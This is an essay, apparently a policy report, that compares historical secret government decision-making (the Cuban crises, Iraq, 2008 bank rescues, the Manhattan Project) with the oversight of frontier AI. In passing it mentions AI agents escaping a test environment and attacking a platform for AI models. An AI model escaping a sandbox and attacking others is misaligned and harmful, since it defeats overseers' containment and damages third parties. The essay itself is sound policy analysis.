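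Kennedy did much better eighteen months later. On 16 October 1962 he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he and a group of advisers argued in private until he told the public on 22 October. Many of the advisers favoured an air strike at first, but by the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade. That December he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. He had brought in people with other experience, such as Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and stayed away from some meetings so that others would talk more freely. His advisers also split into groups, which wrote rival plans and criticised each other's.

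The outsiders didn't improve matters in this case. Kennedy briefed congressional leaders about two hours before his speech, and Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright both urged him to invade. They hadn't had time to go through the arguments that had changed the advisers' minds, so their reaction is partly evidence against consulting people too late. Neither the senators nor the advisers knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. Americans learned this thirty years later.

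The classified US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was better than the public version. Intelligence agencies produced the estimate in about three weeks, at senators' request, and finished it in October 2002. The classified version recorded several objections. The State Department's intelligence bureau wasn't persuaded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Energy Department experts thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. The Air Force's intelligence staff doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread biological weapons.

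The CIA released a public version on 4 October. It acknowledged that "some" specialists doubted the nuclear explanation for the tubes, but not that these included the government's own enrichment experts. It also left out the Air Force's objection and many of the phrases that had marked statements as judgements. Congress authorised the war a week later. Members could have read the full estimate in a secure room, but by most accounts few did. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

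The classified version was also badly wrong, but its readers would at least have known whom to question. A public summary of a confidential AI report could omit the report's caveats in the same way, especially if everyone who has read the original is forbidden to discuss it. Outside experts were able to dispute the government's claims about Fable within days because they could test rival models themselves.

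| | Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Missile crisis, 1962 | Iraq estimate, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew? | Kennedy, CIA planners, military chiefs and a few senior officials | Kennedy, a dozen or more advisers and some experts they called in | Analysts in several agencies, and any member of Congress who read the full text |
| What dissent did the decision-makers hear? | Fulbright's in a meeting, Schlesinger's mostly on paper | A week of open argument between an air strike and a blockade | Written objections, which few members of Congress read |
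| How long did secrecy last? | Parts of the plan leaked before the landing | Six days for the missiles; until 1989 for full confirmation of a secret promise to remove US missiles from Turkey | About nine months for the main objections |
| What came out later? | The hopeless escape route, and a scathing internal CIA report, released in 1998 | The short-range nuclear weapons | The weapons didn't exist |

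These cases prove very little. People remember them because they ended dramatically, and nobody has counted the secret decisions that turned out moderately well. The psychologist Irving Janis used the first two in 1972 to explain *groupthink*, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress its doubts, so they aren't an independent test of his theory. Results also depend on luck. One nervous submarine commander could have started a nuclear war in October 1962, and historians would then cite the same meetings as a warning. Nor can anyone rerun the three decisions in public to compare the results.

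Kennedy planned both the Bay of Pigs invasion and his response to the Cuban missile crisis in secret, with many of the same advisers. The invasion was a fiasco, while his handling of the crisis is widely admired, so secrecy alone doesn't determine how well a decision turns out. Kennedy's choice of whom to invite, and his willingness to let them attack each other's plans, may have mattered more, but that is a guess based on two cases.

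### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Officials also have reason to value privacy because companies may tell them more in confidence, but confidentiality doesn't guarantee this. Lehman Brothers' supervisors could keep what it told them confidential, yet they still missed an accounting device that hid some of its debt. Aviation has a better record of getting people to share information, and it publishes what they share.

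On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect reports of such near misses in 1975. But pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency, NASA, took over the collection. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

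1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, with contact details on a strip that NASA can detach.
2. NASA's analysts may call to ask questions. They then return the strip and remove anything else that might identify the person.
3. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put it on record, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found another violation in the past five years.
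4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and puts de-identified reports in a public database.

The system receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year, so publication evidently doesn't deter people from reporting when they are well protected. The number of reports doesn't show how much of the candour comes from anonymity and how much from the waived penalty, and voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. But the system publishes the lessons from reports while protecting the people who file them, whereas California's law keeps both the company's report and the finding from the public.

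Part of this would carry over to AI fairly easily. An office that only collects and analyses reports, and cannot punish anyone, might hear about problems that a company would hesitate to tell the Commerce Department. Protection for honest mistakes would also encourage reports of near misses, such as agents getting out of a test environment, which the state laws may not require companies to report.

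Anonymity is much harder, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI companies. A notice that "a developer's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform for AI models" would have pointed to OpenAI even if OpenAI had said nothing. A vaguer notice would still leave only a few suspects, and each company could rule itself out. The office could wait to publish until several companies had reported the same capability, but by then defenders might have lost most of their head start. Delay works better for lessons about how tests go wrong, which stay useful for longer.

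AI hazards are also harder to report anonymously than aviation hazards. The FAA can fix a confusing chart without knowing which pilot misread it, but at least one office with the power to halt a model would need to know which company it belongs to. A company that feared a halt order would therefore still have a reason not to report the hazard.

Companies' other fears are harder for a government to remove. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but no official can promise an AI company how its customers, investors and rivals will react. Companies sometimes disclose things despite these fears. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack. But they choose what to disclose, and they would probably be least willing to volunteer a finding that made them look careless.

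Individual employees are a closer match for pilots. The leading companies employ thousands of people, some of whom will notice a problem that their managers would rather not report. NASA's method could hide these employees from the public quite well, but it might not hide them from their employer, because only people with access to an unreleased model could report on it, and a sensitive project may have only a few dozen of them. Employees would therefore need legal protection from retaliation as well as anonymity.

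## The 2008 financial rescues and confidential bank supervision

Bank supervisors have held information that only regulators can see for well over a century, and American officials may borrow their methods for AI. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI, has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times. He chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he had represented Goldman Sachs in the 2008 crisis, and Barclays when it bought Lehman Brothers' assets, as a Wall Street lawyer.

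Of his two models, the SEC mostly requires companies to publish the facts that matter to investors, while the Fed keeps most of what it learns about a bank confidential. In 2008 a handful of officials made enormous decisions based on such confidential information, and later inquiries made much of the record public.

### What bank supervisors may not publish

*Confidential supervisory information* is nonpublic information that the Fed creates or obtains in supervising a financial institution. The definition in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also covers anything derived from that information, so a bank's own memo about an examiner's criticism counts. This information is exempt from federal records requests.

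A bank may show confidential supervisory information to its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) removed the requirement that banks get permission before showing it to consultants and contractors. Other regulators can get it, and congressional committees sometimes do, but depositors, investors and reporters can't.

The main reason for keeping bank examinations secret is the fear of runs. Take a bank that owes its depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans. It can pay everybody if they wait. If it must sell the loans in a hurry, it may get only $70 million for them, and the last depositors in the queue will lose $20 million. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. An examiner's warning or a false rumour could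 start a run. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special* traces both secret examinations and the crime of spreading false rumours about a bank to an age of frequent panics. In some nineteenth-century panics, clearing houses, the private associations through which banks settled payments, also stopped publishing each member's figures and gave only the total.

Confidentiality is also meant to encourage bankers to speak freely to examiners and to protect trade secrets, since examiners see banks' loan files and trading positions.

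The system has critics on both the supervisory and banking sides. Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* calls its legal basis flawed and argues that regulators could release much more without greatly harming their conversations with banks. Tahyar (2019), a banking lawyer, told the Senate that the zone of secrecy had expanded vastly after the crisis, and that officials were making social and economic policy inside it. A bank that disagrees with this kind of pressure from officials can't easily complain in public, because the pressure is confidential.

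Even so, bank supervision is more open than the handling of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Bank regulators publish formal enforcement actions when they issue them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight*. Only the examiner's findings stay secret. An agency can delay publication if it explains in writing why publishing would seriously threaten the bank. If Commerce had followed this practice, it would have published Lutnick's letter and withheld the details of the jailbreak.

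### Four decisions in seven months

The Fed's emergency lending power comes from section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008, that section let the Fed lend to almost any company without Congress's approval in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it.

| Decision in 2008 | What officials knew in confidence | Who decided, and under what power | Public money | When others learned |
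|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, 14–16 March | The firm would run out of cash the next morning | Fed governors, under section 13(3) | $12.9 billion over a weekend, then about $29 billion | The public at once; a full list of the assets in 2010 |
| Lehman Brothers, 14–15 September | Months of data on its cash and collateral | Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson in practice, by one account; the Fed by law | None for the parent company; up to $28 billion for its New York broker | The public when Lehman filed for bankruptcy; the Fed's legal explanation three weeks later |
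| AIG, 16 September | The insurer couldn't meet demands for cash | Fed governors, under section 13(3), with Paulson's support | $85 billion at first | Congressional leaders and the public that evening; who got the money, in March 2009 |
| Nine large banks, 13–14 October | Some of the nine were in doubtful health | Paulson, under the new rescue law | $125 billion | The public the next day; the doubts, officially, a year later |

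The rescue of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, was the fastest. On the evening of Thursday 13 March, its managers told the Fed that lenders would refuse to renew its short-term loans in the morning. The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* explains that an emergency loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act generally needed five votes, and that one governor was on his way back from Helsinki. The others approved the loan under a provision that lets the available members act when there is no time to wait, and sent a record of the vote to the chairmen of the relevant congressional committees. The Fed made the loan through the bank JPMorgan Chase.

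The Fed had approved the credit for up to 28 days, but by Friday evening officials were telling Bear Stearns's chief executive to find a buyer before Monday, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. JPMorgan agreed on Sunday to buy the firm, and the Fed financed about $30 billion of assets that JPMorgan didn't want to take on alone.

This rescue supports letting a few people act overnight, but it does little to justify excluding the public afterwards. The Fed announced the loan within hours, partly because a secret rescue would not have reassured anyone.

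Lehman was the next investment bank to run short of cash, in the second week of September. Paulson went to New York to find it a buyer. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, experts from the biggest banks met at the New York Fed but could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent. A sale to Barclays fell through on Sunday, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

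Officials also had reason for secrecy that weekend because they were bargaining with bankers. A Fed document proposed settling on a maximum sum to support a sale without telling the bankers that the Fed was willing to pay it. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, later said there had been some benefit in not revealing what officials could do. Such secrecy is reasonable when somebody else may pay, but it also leaves everyone guessing about the government's policy.

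One day later the Fed did rescue AIG, an insurer whose main business it had never supervised. AIG had in effect insured other firms' mortgage securities, and when rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September, those firms could demand billions in cash. The Fed lent AIG $85 billion and took a 79.9% stake. Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that evening, but the leaders had no vote on the rescue. When Representative Barney Frank asked whether the Fed had $80 billion, Bernanke replied that it had $800 billion.

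Paulson had the authority of a new law when he called the chief executives of the nine banks to the Treasury on 13 October and asked them to accept government capital. In Brookings' *Reflections by Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson*, he says that the government couldn't force banks to take the money and so had to offer attractive terms. But the officials' talking points, released in 2009 after a records request, included a warning that a bank's regulator would require it to take capital anyway.

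Because the government paid all nine banks at once, outsiders couldn't tell which ones needed help. Officials described the group as healthy, but Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks, and a year later the special inspector general for the rescue programme found that officials had privately worried about several of the banks. Hiding the weak banks among the strong was probably sensible, since a run was a real danger. But officials could have done that without calling them all healthy, and they lost some credibility when Citigroup needed more money.

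### The request for $700 billion

Only one of the main rescues needed a vote in Congress. On 20 September, Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft law that would have let him buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets, with a first report to Congress due after three months. Under the draft, his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency".

Congressional negotiators expanded the draft to more than 100 pages, and on 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day, and American shares lost about $1.2 trillion. The Senate then added higher deposit insurance and many unrelated tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows, and passed the bill on 1 October by 74 votes to 25. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it that afternoon.

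The $1.2 trillion loss can't all be attributed to putting the rescue to a democratic vote. European governments had been rescuing banks the weekend before the first House vote, which would have frightened investors anyway, and shares fell by another 18% in the week after the law passed. The four days between the two House votes hardly delayed any money, because the Treasury didn't make its first payment to a bank until 28 October. The delay may have slowed the return of confidence, which matters in a panic, but nobody can measure that effect well.

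The final law was a good deal better than the draft in several ways:

- Paulson got $250 billion at once, another $100 billion if the president certified the need, and the last $350 billion only if Congress didn't object.
- Courts could review his decisions, although the law limited their power to halt a purchase.
- A special inspector general, a congressional panel, a board of senior officials and Congress's own auditors would all watch the programme.
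- When the Treasury bought assets from a company, it generally had to take a right to shares or debt as well, so that taxpayers gained if the company recovered.
- The Fed had to report each emergency loan to two committees within seven days, including those it had made since March. Its chairman could ask for a report to go only to the committees' leaders.

Debate improved the remedy itself much less. The draft covered mortgage assets, and the final law also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument it thought necessary for stability, a flexibility the Treasury had wanted too. Eleven days after the law passed, the government announced that it was buying bank shares instead. Congress had spent two weeks arguing about a plan that officials then largely set aside. The parts of its work that lasted were the rules on reporting, staging and oversight. A legislature facing an AI emergency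 might do well to spend its limited time on those rules and leave officials some choice of remedy.

Members who had voted no could also watch the market fall. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a commentary by two economists, says that this fall prompted the second vote. Legislators who refused to authorise a halt to an AI model would have no comparable measure of the consequences. Months might pass without incident, which they could take as proof that they had been right.

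### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

Lehman's failure set off a panic in an already bad year. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Anton Valukas, who published a report of about 2,200 pages in March 2010. SEC and New York Fed staff had been working inside Lehman since the Bear Stearns rescue. Valukas found that the SEC knew Lehman was exceeding its own risk limits and that the Fed doubted some of the cash reserves Lehman was reporting. The two agencies didn't always share what they learned, and neither made Lehman correct its public figures.

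They missed a trick called *Repo 105* altogether. It worked like this:

1. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over securities worth $105 for every $100 of cash, and promised to buy them back within days.
2. This was really a loan. Because the securities were worth at least 5% more than the cash, Lehman's accountants recorded it as a sale.
3. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so its published accounts showed a smaller and safer firm.
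4. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

Lehman's Repo 105 transactions took about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of May 2008. Inspectors worked in Lehman's building under a promise of confidentiality, but they had not heard of the transactions. The SEC was supervising the investment banks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the scheme that September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". Federal testing of frontier models under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary.

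The fiercest dispute is over the Fed's claim that it couldn't lend Lehman Brothers enough to save it. Bernanke has said since October 2008 that such a loan would have been illegal because Lehman didn't have enough collateral. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Ball (2016) argues that this claim is false and wasn't the reason the Fed didn't lend.

His simplest argument assumes the worst possible run, in which Lehman has to repay everything at once except its unsecured long-term debt, which wasn't due for at least a year. It borrows the cash from the Fed and pledges all its assets. The collateral left over is

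assets − (liabilities − long-term debt) = net worth + long-term debt.

On realistic valuations, Lehman's assets and liabilities were each about $570 billion, and $115 billion of the liabilities was long-term debt. Lehman would therefore have needed $455 billion to cover the rest, and could have pledged $570 billion of assets, $115 billion more than it needed. Ball thinks the firm would actually have needed about $88 billion to last for some weeks or months. It held at least $131 billion of the kinds of assets that the Fed was already accepting from other investment banks.

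Ball's conclusion is also open to challenge because the formula depends on Lehman's net worth, which he puts between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Cline and Gagnon, two economists at the Peterson Institute, judge in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives* that the firm was probably deeply insolvent. According to the Money and Banking commentary, they estimate its net worth at −$100 billion to −$200 billion. The spare collateral would shrink to $15 billion at the higher figure and become a shortfall of $85 billion at the lower one. A prudent lender also values collateral below its market price. So the answer to Ball's worst case depends on what Lehman's assets were worth, which the bankers at the New York Fed couldn't agree on either.

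In the officials' defense, Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that customers and lenders were already fleeing, so the Fed's money would have left the firm immediately, and taxpayers would have lost tens of billions on a firm that failed anyway. He said everyone who advised him at the New York Fed had told him there wasn't enough collateral. Money and Banking adds that elected politicians should decide whether to support an insolvent firm, and that the financial system was so short of capital by then that another firm would soon have collapsed.

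The officials' points are serious, and the last one may well be right. But Ball found no sign in the surviving record of their discussions that anybody had worked out whether the collateral was sufficient, or had raised section 13(3) as an obstacle. The Commission asked Bernanke in writing for the New York Fed's analysis and the size of the shortfall in dollars. According to Ball, he didn't supply them. Fortune (2015) recounts a New York Times report that some New York Fed economists thought Lehman might qualify for a rescue but that nobody asked them.

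Ball thinks Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although he had no legal authority over the Fed's lending, and that politics influenced him. Critics had harshly attacked the Bear Stearns rescue, and Paulson said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also says the Fed took greater risks in lending to Bear Stearns and AIG than it would have taken with Lehman. AIG's collateral included shares in private insurance companies, which were very hard to value.

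Investigators with subpoena powers and hundreds of interviews haven't settled whether officials were right about Lehman. Officials may have been right and too busy to write down why, but a one-page estimate from that Sunday would have helped a great deal. A court would have been little help, because section 13(3) offered no obvious route to judicial review, as a scholar quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again* points out.

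Bernanke also withheld from Congress his reason for not rescuing Lehman. On 23 September he told senators that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He didn't mention collateral or the law. In 2010 he told the Commission that admitting the Fed had been *unable* to act might have frightened the markets further, and that he regretted not being more straightforward. The hearing was about the request for $700 billion, so senators were deciding whether officials needed new powers without being told that he thought the existing ones had just proved insufficient. His fear about the markets was reasonable, but he could have told the committee's leaders in private.

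### Who got AIG's money

AIG's rescue raised the simpler question of where the money went. In November 2008 the New York Fed set up a company to buy the securities that AIG had insured and so end its obligations. The special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, reported a year later that the banks AIG had insured received $27.1 billion and kept $35 billion in collateral it had already given them, for a total of $62.1 billion, the securities' full face value. Officials had asked eight of the banks to accept less. Seven refused, and UBS offered a 2% discount if the others gave the same.

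The Fed at first declined to name the banks, warning that naming them could destabilise AIG and the markets. AIG published the names in March 2009, under pressure from Congress. Société Générale and Goldman Sachs had received the most from the deal. Barofsky noted that "the sky did not fall", and he found no sign of damage to AIG, the markets or the banks' legitimate interests.

Publication four months after the deal did not cause the harm that officials had predicted. This was the only test of their prediction, and it doesn't prove that the original warning was foolish, because publication on the day of the deal would have been riskier. By the time of publication, the secrecy had also affected the public disclosures that the SEC oversees. Emails that a congressman released in January 2010 showed the New York Fed's lawyers advising AIG to leave details of the payments out of its public filings.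 A government that adopts both of Clayton's models for AI should expect pressure to keep information in the confidential system out of public disclosures.

In 2008, a reporter at Bloomberg, the news company, asked the Fed which banks were borrowing from it and what they had pledged as collateral. The Fed refused to say, arguing that naming borrowers would make them look weak and might cause runs. Bloomberg sued that November, won in 2009 and won again on appeal in 2010. The Supreme Court declined to hear the banks' appeal in March 2011, and the Fed released about 29,000 pages ten days later. No run followed, though by then the loans were more than two years old.

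### How Congress changed the emergency power

By that time, Congress had written a compromise into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Fed must now publish the names of its emergency borrowers, the amounts and the collateral one year after it closes a programme. For ordinary loans to banks, the delay is about two years. The delay gives borrowers time to recover, and the public will eventually find out without having to sue.

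The Act also narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power. The Fed may now use it only for programmes open to a broad group of firms, so it can no longer tailor loans to one company, as it did for Bear Stearns and AIG. It also needs the treasury secretary's approval and may not lend to insolvent borrowers.

The columnist Robert Samuelson wrote in the Sun Journal that this made perfect political sense and no economic sense. When the House later voted for still tighter limits, two successive Fed chairs objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) quotes Janet Yellen's warning that the limits would "essentially repeal" the Fed's ability to act in a crisis, while Jerome Powell wanted the Fed to stay able to respond "flexibly and nimbly". Bernanke had been more sympathetic to rules. He told the Commission that it was very important to take away officials' discretion to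 prop up failing firms, because otherwise lenders would keep expecting rescues.

The Fed has still acted quickly under the existing limits. In March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it opened an emergency programme to all eligible banks with the Treasury's approval.

### Silicon Valley Bank, seven weeks later

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. On 13 March the Fed announced that Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, would lead a review and publish it by 1 May. It published the review on 28 April with more than two dozen confidential documents, which the Federal Reserve (2023) said included letters, examination results and warnings.

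The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* lists documents ranging from a 2017 inspection report to a briefing for the Fed's governors on rising interest rates, dated less than a month before the bank collapsed. One is a November 2021 letter about the bank's planning for a shortage of cash. The Fed decided that the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. According to Reg Report's *Fed set to release Silicon Valley Bank review findings Friday* (2023), Barr had told senators that the Fed would share the material because the bank's disorderly failure threatened the whole system. Barr concluded that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as quoted in Zahn's *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

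Seven weeks is much shorter than the three years Bloomberg waited. The main fear behind the secrecy, a bank run, also no longer applied because the bank had already failed. But the Fed was investigating itself, and the Revolving Door Project's *While Thorough, Fed Report Refuses To Name Names On SVB Failure* praised the documents but criticized the report for not holding any governor responsible by name. Publication was also voluntary, so officials could choose not to publish next time.

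It is unclear whether publishing the warnings earlier would have saved the bank. If depositors had been able to read them, the managers might have fixed the problems sooner, or the depositors might have fled in 2021. The bank's published accounts already showed large losses on its bonds, and most depositors took little notice until March 2023. Secrecy was therefore only part of the trouble. Supervisors knew what was wrong but didn't press the bank hard enough, and outsiders couldn't see that failure.

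### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best argument for bank secrecy doesn't apply well to AI. News that a bank is weak can make it fail, because depositors may withdraw their money, but news that a model can break into hospitals doesn't make the model more capable. The closest equivalent to a bank run would be attackers rushing to exploit an unrepaired flaw, and telling defenders first deals with that. Publicity could also frighten an AI company's investors, but secrecy on those grounds would serve the company's own interest, and securities law usually treats investors' alarm at a material fact as a reason to publish it.

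The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and several hundred failed in the years after 2008, so supervisors can compare one bank with many others and learn from frequent mistakes. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and no comparable record, but a small group is easier to treat alike. Paulson hid which of nine banks was weakest by giving capital to all of them. Officials who feared that a test result would unfairly damage one AI company could similarly examine every comparable model at once and apply the same published rule to each, whereas Lutnick restricted only Anthropic.

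AI officials would probably be weakest in expertise. The Fed had large staffs of economists and examiners, legal rights to inspect banks, and centuries of financial panics to study. Even so, Bernanke told the Commission that regulators couldn't replicate the risk assessments of complicated firms, so they had come to rely on the firms' own assessments while checking that the firms had good systems for making them. The state AI laws rely on companies in much the same way, since the company writes the assessment and the office reads a summary. Lehman's accounts are a warning about that arrangement. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer to a bank examination, if the auditors find what the company hasn't thought to mention and someone with the power to act reads the results.

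Mistakes are easier to undo when the remedy is a loan. Bear Stearns repaid its $12.9 billion the following Monday, with nearly $4 million in interest, and the government eventually made a profit on AIG. The lawsuit over AIG was also about money. In 2015 a federal judge found that the Fed had no right to take its 79.9% stake but awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court later threw out the ruling because the shareholder that sued had no standing. A government can also lift a mistaken halt order and compensate the developer, but letting a dangerous model run is more like letting Lehman fail. Bernanke believed that the Fed had no choice, and Ball believes that it did, but by Monday morning it was too late to save the firm, whichever of them was right.

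## Secret state projects: the atomic bomb and proposals for AI

Officials announced the 2008 rescues within a day or so, but a weapons project can stay secret for much longer. The United States spent about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945 on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Very few of the legislators who voted for the money knew what it was for. People who want the American government to build advanced AI often cite the project as a model.

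### Where the money came from

President Franklin Roosevelt could pay for the early research out of emergency funds he controlled, but the factories cost far more. According to a memo by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945), the War Department took the money from two large, unremarkable parts of its budget, the funds for the Army's Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, Patterson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told a House subcommittee in closed session that the figures were so large because of a project, which they mentioned only "in a general way".

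In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the Speaker of the House and two other House leaders about the Manhattan Project, and a few senators learned of it in June. Congress approved $800 million for the project that year in an innocuous clause. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, only eight of the 531 legislators knew what they were funding. The leaders told their colleagues that the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The project was also easier to hide because it cost less than 1% of what the country spent on the war.

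Harry Truman, then a senator, ran a committee that looked for waste in war contracts, and the atomic bomb project's enormous, unexplained factories were obvious targets. In June 1943 Secretary of War Stimson asked him not to investigate one of them, and Truman agreed at once. When Truman asked about the project again the next year, Stimson refused and called him a nuisance in his diary. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but still got no proper briefing. He heard the full story on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt's death had made him president and 103 days before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. By then the project's head, General Leslie Groves, could estimate that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945).

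### What the secrecy achieved

Secrecy kept the bomb a surprise to Japan and protected the project from interference at home, and Groves wanted it for both reasons. His biographer, Robert Norris, writes that Groves hoped to keep Congress and other bodies uninformed, and meant to limit discussion of the bomb's use to a small group of officials.

The project's secrecy worked less well against spies. In June 1945, when most members of Congress didn't know about the bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy, and historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union a year or two. Information also leaked within the United States. Aftergood (2014) notes that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, and Patterson admitted that members of Congress had heard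 "a good deal" from their constituents.

The secrecy also meant that Congress couldn't ask whether the project should continue after its original purpose was gone, though somebody should have asked. The Americans had started out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. That fear lasted until 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found that the Germans had made little progress, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The project continued at full speed, now with the aim of defeating Japan. This may well have been right, but Congress knew neither the old reason nor the new one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left over the change, on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. A state AI project that began with a confidential report about a foreign rival could likewise continue after the report was no longer true.

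### What the scientists could argue about in private

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a small group that Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how scientists in Chicago then formed a committee of their own under the physicist James Franck. Its seven members included Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research out of the journals in 1939. Ten days later they finished the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually known as the Franck Report. They argued as follows:

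1. The bomb can't stay a "secret weapon" for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere know the basic facts.
2. Once other countries learn of it, a nuclear arms race will begin unless there is effective international control.
3. Control needs trust, and a surprise attack on a city would destroy it.
4. The United States should therefore demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

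They also doubted that Americans would approve of using such a weapon first if they understood what it did.

A panel of four senior physicists answered on 16 June. In the *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work beforehand, but they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group did not persuade Stimson and his advisers, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, which Stalin already knew.

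People with security clearances did have a fairly good debate. A public debate probably would not have spared Hiroshima. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the bombing, although they were answering just as the war ended. The better argument against the secrecy concerns what came next. The scientists were right about the American monopoly, which lasted four years, and about the arms race. If the public had spent the spring of 1945 thinking about international control, it might have pressed for it harder, or at least earlier.

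The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, and censors had cut parts of the published version. The historian Alex Wellerstein restored them in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). His book *Restricted Data* (2021) traces how improvised wartime secrecy became a permanent system. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the war ended, Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by default until officials chose to release it.

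### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some physicists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The debate lasted about four months, and by the usual estimates no more than a hundred people took part.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected that its power had no limit, so it would be used mainly to kill civilians. Six thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other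 countries to join it in renouncing the weapon.

The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. They thought it could name the bomb's main fuel and the scale of the destruction without revealing how to set the bomb off. The first proposal to publish findings about AI models that can hack while withholding the method came 76 years later. Truman didn't declassify the information. When Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the superbomb on television in November, Truman responded by ordering a crackdown on leaks.

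The commissioners sided with the scientists by three votes to two, and Truman then handed the question to a committee of the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He announced the decision the same day, and two days later British police arrested Fuchs, who had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946.

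A wider debate might not have changed the result. The few legislators who knew, led by Senator Brien McMahon, pushed hard for the bomb, so it isn't obvious that telling more of them would have helped the advisers. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity.

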